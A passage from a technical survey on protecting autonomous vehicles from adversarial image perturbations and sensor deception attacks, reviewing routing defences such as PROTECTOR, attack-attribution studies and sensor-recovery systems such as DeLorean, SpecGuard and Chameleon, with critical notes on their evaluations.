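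## Recognising the type of perturbation in an image and sending it to a specialised model

Steering, processing time and frame rate reveal little about a perturbation that the attacker prepared in advance, but the image still contains it. If a network could identify the type of perturbation from the image, the vehicle could send the image to a model trained against that type.

In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (2022), Maini, Chen and colleagues describe PROTECTOR, a system that identifies the type of perturbation in an image and sends the image to a model specialised for that type. They tested it on small benchmark images. Other researchers have tried to recover more detail, such as the algorithm that computed the perturbation and the network it targeted.

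### How PROTECTOR works

PROTECTOR consists of several specialists and one perturbation classifier. Each specialist is an image classifier that has had adversarial training against a single perturbation type. The perturbation classifier learns to name the type. An incoming image then goes through three steps:

1. The perturbation classifier reads the image and picks the most likely type, for example $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$.
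2. The system passes the same image to the specialist for that type.
3. The specialist's label becomes the final answer.

If $g(x)$ is the type that the perturbation classifier picks for image $x$, and $f_k$ is the specialist for type $k$, the whole system computes

$$F(x) = f_{g(x)}(x).$$

No specialist has to resist every type, so the system avoids the compromise that a single general network has to make.

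Choosing a specialised model by the type of perturbation only works if different types leave different traces. Maini and colleagues prove that they do in a simple artificial task, and support the proof with experiments on several types of attack. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier proved that two attacks are impossible to tell apart in their own setting, but that result depends on the attack sizes they chose, so only experiments can show whether real images behave the same way.

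### Why fooling the first network may weaken the attack

An attacker can ignore the perturbation classifier and try to fool the specialist trained against the attack. The attacker can also try to make the classifier pick the wrong type, so that the image goes to a specialist with no training against that attack, but the same perturbation then has to fool both networks. Maini and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between fooling the classifier and fooling the specialist, which makes a strong attack on the whole system harder to build.

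A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 shows how the conflict can arise. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that changes every value by 8 brightness levels out of 255 has an $\ell_2$ size of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

A common limit for $\ell_2$ attacks on these pictures is 0.5. To stay within it, the attacker would have to cut each change from 8 levels to about 2.3. The smaller perturbation would satisfy both limits, so the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ specialists would both have been trained against perturbations of that size.

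However, the perturbation classifier is a neural network and doesn't measure these sizes directly. A small computed change might make it pick the wrong type without weakening the rest of the attack. The argument therefore assumes that the classifier is hard to fool. It also assumes that each attack belongs to a single type, although an attacker can combine types.

On a road, nearly every image is clean, and adversarial training generally lowers accuracy on clean images. Engineers would therefore want to send images that show no sign of attack to an ordinary, undefended network. But an attacker could then try to make an attacked image pass as clean. An undefended network can be fooled by perturbations too small to recognise reliably, so the attacker would no longer face the same conflict. Sending every image to a specialised model would prevent this but make perception less accurate in everyday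 driving.

### A gain of over 5%

PROTECTOR outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The attacker could choose among $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Maini and colleagues also report large gains when they added spatial attacks, which shift parts of the image, and recolouring attacks.

PROTECTOR's 5% gain is larger than earlier results would suggest. In Maini, Wong and Kolter's 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments, perfect routing to the specialists could have raised union accuracy by at most 3.7 percentage points over the general network, because the $\ell_\infty$ specialist often failed against its own type of attack. PROTECTOR may have had stronger specialists, different attack limits or a weaker baseline, or the 5% may be a relative improvement.

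A convincing test would have to attack both stages together. This is difficult with ordinary PGD because the choice of specialist is a hard switch. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the choice as it was, so the gradient gives no hint of how to flip it. An attack can fail for this reason alone and make the defence look stronger than it is. The tester could instead choose a target specialist $j$ and search for a perturbation $r$ of type $i$ that solves

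$$\max_{r \in S_i}\; L\big(f_j(x+r),\, y\big) - \lambda\, L_g\big(x+r,\, j\big).$$

The first term rewards fooling specialist $j$ about the correct label $y$. In the second, $L_g$ is the perturbation classifier's loss for the label "type $j$", so keeping it low steers the image to that specialist. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. With three attack types and three specialists, the tester would run nine searches for each image and count the defence as beaten if any succeeded.

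No independent team appears to have published a test of PROTECTOR against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. This gap matters because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that their designers had already tried to test against adaptive attackers.

### The reverse engineering of deceptions

PROTECTOR only has to identify the broad type of a perturbation. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had a more ambitious goal in its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions programme, which aimed to develop ways to recover the tools behind an attack automatically. The programme covered falsified media as well as adversarial perturbations.

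Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) had a largely forensic purpose in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*. They hoped that identifying an attacker's methods would eventually help investigators identify the group responsible. A vehicle has only a fraction of a second to analyse an image that an investigator could study for hours.

Dotter and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 and MNIST images with three algorithms: FGSM; DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label; and Carlini & Wagner, a slower method that balances the size of the change against the strength of the error. They kept only the attacks that worked and trained a network to identify the algorithm from the attacked image. The network was right 50% to 78% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 33% for guessing, and 66% to 100% of the time on MNIST.

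Attack settings were harder to identify. The classifier couldn't tell three DeepFool settings apart on CIFAR-10, where it scored 28% to 36%, about the same as guessing. Distinguishing $\ell_2$ from $\ell_\infty$ versions of the same algorithm is more relevant to routing. The classifier did so 70% to 90% of the time for FGSM on CIFAR-10, but only 60% of the time for DeepFool, where guessing would give 50%.

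The classifier may have distinguished the attacks by the size of their perturbations rather than by a trace specific to each algorithm. Dotter and colleagues tried to check this by comparing perturbations of similar size, but the groups were too uneven to support a conclusion. They also assumed that another system had already detected the attack, and gave the classifier no "unknown" label.

In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) used larger photographs from ImageNet. They computed FGSM and PGD attacks against two networks, each at several settings, which gave 12 attack classes, and added a class for clean images. A network that read the images directly identified the exact class 92.8% of the time. For the simpler choice between clean, FGSM and PGD, counts of how often each pair of brightness values appeared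 in neighbouring pixels worked better than the images themselves, with an accuracy of 97.8%. Goebel and colleagues used these counts because an attack disturbs the usual similarity between neighbouring pixels.

The weakest attacks were the hardest to recognise. When FGSM changed pixel values by a single brightness level, the network that read images directly misclassified as clean 24% of the attacks computed against one of the two target networks. A vehicle that sends clean images to an undefended network would send all of these attacked images there too.

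Goebel and colleagues also estimated each attack's settings. Their estimates of step size were useful, but their best estimate of the number of PGD steps had a typical error of 3.4, when the true numbers were 8, 12 and 16. If these were equally common, always guessing 12 would have given an error of 3.3. The method could therefore identify an attack as PGD but could not usefully estimate its number of steps.

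### Separating the perturbation from the picture

Attack algorithms are much easier to identify from the perturbation alone than from the whole attacked image, where the picture content hides most of the evidence. Subtracting the original image from the attacked one isolates the perturbation, but a vehicle doesn't have the original, so it has to estimate the clean image.

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, did this with ordinary JPEG compression, which tends to discard fine detail, including much of a perturbation. They compressed each attacked image $x'$ and subtracted the result:

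$$\hat{\delta} = x' - \text{JPEG}(x').$$

The difference $\hat{\delta}$ is an estimate of the perturbation, which they call a fingerprint. It also contains some harmless detail from the picture.

The tests used Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The 17 classes were four attacks at four strengths each, plus a digital patch, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A ResNet-50 network, a larger version of ResNet-18, identified the class 99.4% of the time from the true perturbation, but only 54.8% of the time from the attacked image. With JPEG fingerprints, it reached 85.05%.

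Most of the difficulty came from weak attacks. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more strengths of one attack, closer together and mostly weaker, accuracy with the JPEG fingerprints fell to 72.1%. This drop matters less for routing, since strong and weak versions of the same attack would go to the same specialist. The test had no class for clean images, so the 85% accuracy does not measure false alarms. Nicholson and Emanuele also did not test adaptive attacks or attacks absent from training.

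Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to reconstruct the clean image, so that each reconstruction would resemble the original in its pixels and internal features and receive the same label. A second network took the input image, along with the difference between the input and the reconstruction, and classified the image as clean or as one of five attacks. The two networks were trained together, so the first also learned to leave details in the difference that helped the second classify the image.

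On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 57.5% to 94.2%, as high as with the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and larger images, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 85.5%, compared with 95.7% with the true perturbation. The system recognised 99.7% of clean Tiny ImageNet images, up from 62.5% when it used the images alone.

The reconstructions also repaired much of the damage. Under PGD, a ResNet-50 classifier labelled only 2.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but 90.9% after reconstruction. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose less, from 0.3% to 37.8%. Souri and colleagues did not intend the system as a defence, and they did not design their attacks to account for the reconstruction. Still, the result weakens the case for routing, because a vehicle that has to estimate the clean image to identify the attack could use that estimate instead of choosing a specialised model.

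### What happens when the attacker knows the method

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, focused on recovering the perturbation accurately. They attacked five networks on ImageNet with FGSM, PGD and Carlini & Wagner, for 15 combinations of network and attack, and trained a denoiser to remove the perturbation. For a recovery to count as good, the cleaned image had to receive the same label as the original, and the recovered perturbation, added to the original, had to cause the same mistake as the real one.

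The denoiser passed the first test on 85.7% of images and the second on 80.4%. It also worked on some attacks absent from training, scoring 94.6% and 88.4% on AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. For an attack that moves pixel brightness from place to place, it often repaired the image without capturing what the attacker had done. The cleaned image had the right label 97.5% of the time, but the recovered perturbation caused the same mistake only 37.5% of the time.

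When Gong and colleagues then let the attacker run PGD through the denoiser, the first figure fell to 36.3% and the second to 57.1%. This experiment didn't test PROTECTOR, but it shows how much worse a method for analysing perturbations can perform when the attacker takes it into account.

For an unfamiliar attack, they also suggest estimating its perturbation, applying each known attack to the cleaned image, and looking for the one with the most similar result. In their example, this matched PGD computed against an unfamiliar network to PGD computed against a familiar one. They give no overall success rate, and trying every known attack on each image would be far too slow for driving.

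### Working out which network the attacker used

Perturbations also contain information about the network they were computed against, because the gradient depends on that network's weights. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) used seven methods to attack 135 networks. The networks differed in their overall design, the size of their image filters, the function each neuron applies, and the share of weights set to zero. The researchers then used a small network to try to infer these properties from the attacks.

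In the main test on CIFAR-10, the overall design was fixed and the other three properties had three possible values each, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. With PGD at 8 brightness levels, the network was right 66.6% of the time when given the attacked image, 83.2% when given an estimated perturbation and 95.1% when given the true one. It did much worse on Square, a random-search attack that doesn't use the gradient, with an accuracy of only 44.4% even when given the true perturbation.

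Unlike the attack type, this could indicate whether an attacker has the manufacturer's network. An outside attacker might compute a perturbation against an imitation of it. If the perturbation points to a different design, the attacker probably doesn't have the real one. A match would suggest that someone had obtained the network, though many networks share the same broad properties.

Yao and colleagues also propose responding to an attack by switching to a network whose properties differ from those of the attacker's network. But they found that the attacks that transfer most easily between networks are the hardest to trace. The vehicle would therefore have the least information about the attacks most likely to work on its replacement network.

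The table gives classification accuracy, in per cent, for the studies that report it. The studies differ in the number of classes and the strength of the attacks, so the table does not rank them.

| Study and images | Classes | Guessing | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotter and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 algorithms | 33 | 50–78 | – | – |
| Goebel and colleagues, ImageNet | 12 attack classes and clean | 8 | 92.8 | – | – |
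| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 attacks and clean | 17 | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 5 attacks and clean | 17 | 59.4 | 85.5 | 95.7 |
| Nicholson and Emanuele, Imagenette | 17 attack classes | 6 | 54.8 | 85.05 | 99.4 |
| Yao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 under PGD | 3 values for each of 3 properties | 33 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 95.1 |

### Printed patches and processed images

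In all these studies, the attacks altered stored images, and the classifiers received the altered pixels unchanged. On a vehicle, this best matches a case where a post-compromise attacker changes the image just before it enters the driving network and a monitor reads the same copy. If the attacker changes the image earlier, cropping and resizing will blend neighbouring pixels and may blur the traces. JPEG compression after the attack would be a particular problem for Nicholson and Emanuele's method because it would remove much of the detail that makes up the fingerprint.

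The results for patches are especially easy to misread. Souri and colleagues recognised over 99% of patch attacks, but their patches were purely digital and changed pixel values by at most 16 brightness levels. A printed patch is usually plainly visible, and the camera captures it through a lens, in changing light and from different distances and angles. Gong and colleagues note that physical attacks need much larger perturbations to work in such conditions. Subtracting a "clean image" also makes little sense when the patch is a real object in the scene. For a patch on a sign, finding its position would probably be more useful than identifying the algorithm that designed it.

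### Using several video frames

Video gives a monitor more evidence than a single photograph. A perturbation prepared in advance, like the one *UniAda* added to every frame of a driving video, stays the same while the scene changes. A monitor could average its estimates of the perturbation over several frames, which would preserve the perturbation and reduce the scene detail left in the estimates. If that leftover detail were independent from frame to frame, averaging nine frames would cut it to a third. Nine frames take 0.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels four metres in that time. None of the studies above tried this method, and it wouldn't work against an attack that computes a new perturbation for every frame.

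Video also makes small error rates more serious. In Goebel and colleagues' test, the method based on neighbouring pixels misclassified 5.9% of clean images as attacks. At 30 frames a second, that rate would cause nearly two false alarms a second. The 0.3% error rate on clean images that Souri and colleagues reported for Tiny ImageNet would cause one about every 11 seconds.

A false alarm in a routing system changes which network controls the vehicle. Networks trained differently may output slightly different points to steer towards, so frequent switching could make the steering jerk even when both points are safe. PROTECTOR's benchmarks would not reveal this, because they use unrelated images that each need only one label.

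### Attack types absent from training

A perturbation classifier can choose only from the types it knows, but an unfamiliar attack may resemble a familiar one. Yao and colleagues found that a network trained on one attack could often infer properties of the attacked network from other attacks in the same family, such as two $\ell_\infty$ attacks or two attacks that query the target network. This test did not cover identifying the type of attack, but it suggests that a new $\ell_\infty$ algorithm might still be sent to the right specialised model. A projected image or a new kind of patch belongs to none of these families.

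*Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) proposes updating the defence with a few samples of each new attack, while keeping some older samples so that it still works against earlier attacks. For a fleet of cars, this could limit how long a new attack works, but it would not help the first cars attacked, and someone would have to recognise and collect the samples. The design also assumes that attackers know the classifier's architecture but are unaware of the defence. Their ignorance of the defence is hard to guarantee when the software is installed in thousands of cars.

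Other recent defences are designed to work without identifying the type of perturbation. *Class Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (2025) aims to resist types absent from training by doing extra computation on each image. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) keeps part of the routing idea, with an attack detector and separate encoders for clean and attacked images, but doesn't need a specialist for each type. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) is closer to PROTECTOR because it still matches specialists to each input.

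### Memory and computing time

Storing the specialists would be the easier part on a small vehicle. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which occupy around 45 megabytes at four bytes each. Three specialists and one ordinary network would need about 180 megabytes, a small share of the several gigabytes on a Jetson Orin NX. Larger driving networks would need more, but the vehicle could store one main network and a small set of weight adjustments for each type, much as AdROD does for its generated detectors. Engineers would have to check that these adjustments preserve the benefits of adversarial training.

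Time is a tighter limit. Only one specialist has to run on each frame, but the system can't choose it until the perturbation classifier has finished. The ResNet-50 that Nicholson and Emanuele used needs more than twice as much arithmetic per image as the ResNet-18 that steers the small vehicles. The network that Yao and colleagues used to trace attacks has only 150,000 weights, but it works best when a denoiser called DnCNN supplies an estimate of the perturbation.

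DnCNN is also small, with about 560,000 weights in its standard 17-layer form, but it applies nearly all of them at every pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore takes about 28 billion multiplications, roughly 15 times as many as ResNet-18 needs. This would be hard to fit into the 33 milliseconds between frames while leaving time for the driving network. JPEG fingerprints don't require the denoiser, so they are more practical for a small computer, provided that a much smaller network than ResNet-50 can classify them.

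## Finding the compromised sensor and replacing only its readings

Working out which sensor is giving false readings can take far less computation than recognising a perturbation in an image, which needs at least one extra neural network. On some vehicles, knowing which sensor is compromised is enough to choose a response. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, tested this idea with DeLorean, a system for drones and small ground rovers. DeLorean finds the compromised sensors, replaces their readings with estimates and keeps using the others. The paper measures the benefit of this approach by comparing DeLorean with a recovery method that stops using every sensor once an alarm sounds.

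The vehicles have up to five types of sensor: GPS for position and velocity, a gyroscope for orientation and rotation, an accelerometer, a magnetometer for compass heading, and a barometer for altitude. The attacker can falsify the readings from any combination of them.

### From an alarm to a named sensor

DeLorean starts with an existing attack detector. A model of the vehicle predicts its next state $x'(t)$, and the detector compares this with the state $x(t)$ estimated from the sensors. If the residual $|x'(t) - x(t)|$ exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't show which sensor is compromised, because the vehicle's software blends readings from several sensors into each estimate.

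To find the sensor, DeLorean looks at 18 quantities: position, velocity, acceleration, orientation, rotation rate and magnetic field, each along three axes. For each quantity $i$, it takes the last four values and calculates two errors, which are simply the jumps between neighbouring values:

$$e_{i,t-1} = |x_{i,t-2} - x_{i,t-3}|, \qquad e_{i,t} = |x_{i,t} - x_{i,t-1}|$$

It compares both with a threshold based on 15 to 25 flights or drives without an attack:

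$$\delta_i = \text{median}(e_i) + 3 \times \text{standard deviation}(e_i)$$

The next step uses a factor graph, which splits a large probability calculation into small functions of a few variables each. The function for quantity $i$ is

$$f_i(e_{i,t-1}, e_{i,t}, s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e_{i,t-1} > \delta_i,\; e_{i,t} > \delta_i \text{ and } s_i = \text{malicious} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

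where $s_i$ is the possible verdict on that quantity, malicious or benign. If the resulting probability of "malicious" is above 0.5, DeLorean treats the sensor behind that quantity as compromised. Since the function returns only 0 or 1, the rule amounts to a threshold test that a quantity has to fail twice.

Suppose someone spoofs the GPS of the Pixhawk drone, one of the four real vehicles in the study. Its threshold for position along the $x$ axis is 3.4 metres. If four successive positions read 100, 112, 119 and 131 metres, both errors are 12 metres, which exceeds the threshold, so the function returns 1. The drone's roll angle changes by a degree or two per step, far below its threshold of 12.2 degrees, so the function for that angle returns 0. DeLorean therefore stops using the GPS and keeps the gyroscope.

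However, the formula can miss errors that persist or grow slowly. If the positions read 100, 120, 120.5 and 121 metres, the errors are 20 metres and 0.5 metres, and the function returns 0 even though the position is still 20 metres wrong. A false position that drifted by ten centimetres per step would never cross the threshold. Dash and colleagues used false offsets that varied, and the vehicle's filtering may spread a single jump over several steps, so their tests may rarely have exposed this weakness.

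### Rebuilding the false readings

Until an alarm sounds, DeLorean records the vehicle's state in consecutive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds and keeps the last complete one. When an alarm sounds, it discards the unfinished window, because the attack may have begun before the alarm, and goes back to the last complete one. Dash and colleagues chose the window lengths by measuring how long a stealthy attack that added a persistent false offset to the GPS could go undetected.

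From the last trusted state, a motion model works forward to the present using the commands that the vehicle sent to its motors. For a rover, the model is a form of the bicycle model:

$$\beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f + l_r}\tan\gamma\right), \qquad \dot{x} = v\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the steering angle, $v$ the speed and $\psi$ the heading. The angle $\beta$ is the difference between the direction the rover points and the direction it moves, and $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from its centre of mass to the front and rear axles.

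In the GPS example, DeLorean then combines position and velocity from the model with orientation and acceleration from live sensors. A recovery controller uses this combined state to steer the vehicle back to its path. The controller is a linear quadratic regulator, which weighs deviation from the path against the effort of correcting it.

The age of the stored history limits how well this works. The trusted record ends where the unfinished window began, so the model may have to cover 15 seconds before recovery starts. A car at 30 miles an hour travels more than 200 metres in that time, and small errors in speed and heading add up. In one simulated drone flight, a slowly growing attack outlasted a window, corrupted the stored history and pushed the drone 3.28 metres off its path. The drone still recovered, but on a road that distance is about the width of a lane.

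### What targeting gained

Dash and colleagues compared DeLorean with LQR-O, which uses the same type of controller but stops using all sensors during an attack. In a test on the real Pixhawk drone, they attacked the GPS and accelerometer during take-off, when the drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres. With no live readings, LQR-O calculated that the drone was still too low and sent it up to 18 metres. During a second attack, it landed the drone 15 metres from the target. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path during take-off and landed it at the target.

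The table gives results from simulated missions. A diagnosis counts as correct if it identifies the sensors under attack, and the delay is the increase in mission time.

| Sensors attacked | Correct diagnosis, DeLorean | Correct diagnosis, best other method | Delay, DeLorean | Delay, LQR-O | Success, DeLorean | Success, LQR-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 2.4% | 14.5% | 100% | 90% |
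| 2 | 100% | 60% | 3.7% | 14.7% | 100% | 84% |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 7.8% | 14.5% | 100% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 88% | 82% |
| 5 | – | – | 12.6% | 12.6% | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, all five sensors are compromised, so DeLorean has none left to keep, and both methods carry out the same recovery with the same result. DeLorean's advantage in the rows above therefore comes from the sensors it kept in use.

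The difference in delay is more convincing than the difference in success rate. The paper describes 100 missions for each method across all five rows, but 20 missions per row can't produce success rates of 82% and 84%, so it is unclear how many missions each rate is based on. If each row had 50 missions, LQR-O's 90% would mean five failures, compared with none for DeLorean, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

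DeLorean's diagnosis was right 95% of the time on average, compared with 56% to 62.5% for three simpler methods. Dash and colleagues adapted these methods from attack detectors that were not designed for diagnosis. These methods checked only the latest residual, whereas DeLorean required the error to persist. That requirement alone may explain some of the gain, so a simple threshold test with the same requirement would have been a fairer comparison.

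The false-alarm rate was 5% (one of 20 simulated flights in wind), compared with 15% to 20% for the other methods. With so few flights, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

On the four real vehicles (three drones and a rover), the diagnosis was right in 92% to 98% of cases on average, and none crashed. When the team attacked three sensors on the Sky Viper drone and the Aion rover, the diagnosis was right only 80% of the time but every mission succeeded, so an imperfect diagnosis did not always prevent recovery.

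These results come from conditions much easier than road driving. Dash and colleagues emulated the attacks by adding false values to the readings in software, started every mission in a place without attacks and put no obstacles in the vehicle's path. They counted a mission as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its target, which could put a car three lanes away. None of the attacks targeted a camera or lidar.

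### A second test, with sensors that overlap

A separate group, Andersson and Dán (2026), reached a similar conclusion on a much simpler system in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*. They simulated a cart that has to keep a pole balanced upright, using a wheel encoder that measures position and speed, a motion sensor, and an external camera. The simulated camera outputs only two numbers, the cart's position and the pole's angle.

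Their system, LASE-AD, represents the sensors and the estimates they feed as a graph. Estimate $j$ counts as compromised if any sensor that contributes to it is under attack:

$$s_j = \max_{i \in N(j)} z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if sensor $i$ is under attack and 0 if not, and $N(j)$ is the set of sensors that feed estimate $j$. An alarm about position alone could come from the encoder or the camera. Alarms about both position and speed point to the encoder, because it feeds both estimates. LASE-AD updates a probability for each sensor as alarms arrive and stops using the sensors it classifies as compromised.

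If it remains unclear whether a sensor is compromised, LASE-AD can test it. It predicts how the system will behave with and without that sensor's readings, then chooses a command that makes the two predictions as different as possible, considering only commands that should be safe under both. The next measurement shows which prediction was closer. This works only if the effect of a command depends on the state of the system. On a car, the test might be a slight change in steering, though nobody has tried it there.

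In one scenario, the attacks on the encoder and the motion sensor overlapped for two seconds. After the encoder attack ended, a version of LASE-AD that ran no tests kept flagging the encoder as suspect for longer than the version with tests.

Andersson and Dán also tried a method that ignores all sensors after an alarm and relies on prediction. It received a signal when the attack ended, which a real vehicle would not get, but it still dropped the pole in all 50 runs of each of the longer attacks because its predictions drifted. LASE-AD failed far less often because it could keep correcting its estimate with the remaining sensors. LASE-AD's advantage is probably larger here than it would be for a rover on flat ground, since a balanced pole falls within seconds if the estimate is wrong.

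### Recovery with obstacles

DeLorean's high success rate fell in a later test with obstacles. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) flew and drove simulated vehicles through settings such as city streets and parks. Vehicles using DeLorean completed about 46% of missions under attack, and 81% of the failures were collisions.

SpecGuard completed 92.1% with no collisions. It uses DeLorean's own methods to find the compromised sensor and rebuild its readings, so it isn't an alternative to diagnosis. What changes is the controller that takes over afterwards. Dash and colleagues trained this controller by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it for keeping to rules such as staying more than five metres from obstacles. For an obstacle at distance $d$, the reward is

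$$\rho(d) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{1+e^{-k(d-5)}} - 1 & \text{if } d < 5 \\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } d > 5 \end{cases}$$

where $k$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the vehicle gets closer. The graded reward matters, because controllers trained with a simple pass or fail broke about a quarter of the rules even without an attack. Those trained with graded rewards broke none.

The team then removed one part of SpecGuard at a time. With rebuilt readings but the vehicle's ordinary controller, 45.8% of missions succeeded. Training the recovery controller without rebuilt readings also roughly halved the success rate. Safe recovery therefore depended on good estimates of the vehicle's state and a controller trained for recovery, as well as a correct diagnosis.

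The comparison may understate DeLorean's performance. The *SpecGuard* paper describes DeLorean as relying on the vehicle's ordinary controller, but the original DeLorean tests used a separate recovery controller. If the later tests left out that recovery controller, the 46% figure describes a weaker version of DeLorean. SpecGuard's main tests also involved attacks on only one sensor at a time. When the team attacked GPS and gyroscope together, SpecGuard failed to prevent 24% of the rule violations the attacks were meant to cause, compared with 13.5% in the main test.

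### Recovery without a diagnosis

Some methods recover the vehicle without identifying the compromised sensor. PID-Piper, an earlier system from the same group, uses a learned model to calculate commands that are less sensitive to false readings. In the DeLorean experiments, both PID-Piper and DeLorean completed every mission when one sensor was under attack. PID-Piper's success rate dropped to 20% with two sensors under attack, and it crashed every time with three or more. SSR, which replaces physical sensors with simulated ones, succeeded 64% of the time with one sensor under attack, 20% with two and never with three or more. Diagnosis was therefore not necessary to complete the mission when a single sensor was attacked, but it became valuable when attackers reached several, though not all, of the sensors.

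A newer method, *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), trains a drone's controller to respond to attacks without a separate step to identify the compromised sensor. It first trains the controller together with a network that receives the true details of each attack: which sensor was affected, how large the error was and how long it lasted. It then trains a second network to produce the same internal description of the drone's state from recent sensor readings alone. In flight, the controller uses this second network.

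On a simulated drone, ARMOR completed 88% of missions on average across attacks on five sensors, and it never crashed. A controller with generic hardening through ordinary adversarial training completed 83% and didn't crash either. ARMOR's gain was five percentage points, which is small given how much extra information about the attacks it used.

The difference was much larger on unfamiliar attacks. After training only on GPS attacks, ARMOR completed 60% of missions under gyroscope attacks and the hardened controller completed none. After training only on gyroscope attacks, ARMOR completed 70% of missions under GPS attacks and the hardened controller completed 5%. ARMOR still failed in 30% to 40% of these missions. DeLorean needs no examples of attacks to set its thresholds, so a new way of falsifying GPS shouldn't affect its performance as long as the false readings jump enough.

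Dash and colleagues did not compare ARMOR with DeLorean. ARMOR's 88% and DeLorean's 100% for single-sensor attacks come from different simulators, and the vehicle had to finish within 5 metres of the target in ARMOR's tests but within 10 metres in DeLorean's.

### When the location of an attack is enough

DeLorean identifies which sensor is under attack, but not the class of attack. This was enough in its own tests. Whether an attacker spoofs the GPS by radio or alters its readings inside the computer, the position is wrong and the drone can replace it in the same way. The experiments don't clearly separate these two cases, because they simulate radio and sound attacks by changing values in software.

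A vehicle can drive out of range of a roadside transmitter, but an intruder in the software could go on to falsify the stored history or the diagnosis.

An attack on the software also needs a different repair. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes a system for handling attacks that exploit memory errors to take control of a program, for example by sending it more data than it has reserved space for. The system divides the software of a drone or rover into 12 to 26 compartments, each responsible for a task such as updating the altitude. Before deployment, it trains a small neural network to imitate each compartment, using recordings of more than 100 missions per vehicle.

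While the vehicle runs, existing checks detect forbidden jumps within the program and forbidden writes to memory. A violation shows which compartment is compromised. Chameleon disables that compartment and sends its inputs to the imitation instead. The imitation is unlikely to contain the same memory error because it only multiplies and adds fixed-size lists of numbers.

In five simulated missions under attack, vehicles with Chameleon ended an average of 7.8 metres from their targets. Chameleon's worst result was 9.6 metres, just inside the 10-metre limit for success. With Gecko, an earlier method that replaces the compartment's output with default values, the average was 48.2 metres, and with no protection it was 271 metres. Salehi and Pattabiraman had to rebuild parts of Gecko, and they did not test its option of using handwritten replacements.

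A false alarm does little harm with this design. When the team replaced a compartment even though there was no attack, all ten missions succeeded. However, the vehicles ended an average of 5.4 metres from their targets, which is a large error for a car.

Chameleon and DeLorean could not replace each other. If the GPS is spoofed, an imitation of the position software will still process the false position, and if an attacker controls the steering program, rebuilt GPS readings won't help. The vehicle therefore has to tell a sensor attack from a software attack, but it may not need a classifier to do so. The two systems have separate alarms, one based on the vehicle's motion and the other on how its programs run, and each alarm triggers its own repair.

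Neither alarm fully handles attacks that change data without disturbing a program's flow. Chameleon covers attackers who hijack a program, so the man-in-the-middle attacks on the small research vehicles, which changed steering values on their way to the controller, are outside its scope. DeLorean might detect the resulting motion, but it can only identify a sensor as the cause.

### What would have to change for cameras and lidar

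A motion model can replace GPS readings because a vehicle's next position depends mostly on its current position, speed and steering. It can't generate the next camera image or lidar scan in the same way, because those also depend on everything else on the road.

The first difficulty is telling an attack from a real event. DeLorean treats large, repeated jumps as signs of an attack, but a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van also causes a large, sudden change in a camera image, which the car must not discard. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020), in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, describe the same danger for simpler readings. If the car ahead brakes hard and the monitor mistakes the sudden change for a false reading, the car behind may not brake in time.

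Their solution is to include the car ahead in the motion model:

$$\dot{v}_n(t) = f\big(v_n(t-\tau),\; d_n(t-\tau),\; \dot{d}_n(t-\tau)\big)$$

The acceleration of car $n$ responds, after a delay $\tau$, to its own speed $v_n$, the gap $d_n$ to the car ahead and the rate at which that gap is changing. The model can therefore account for hard braking by the car in front. The method can estimate the following car's position and speed when that car's own readings are false, but it needs reliable information about the leading car and predicts only these two values, not an image.

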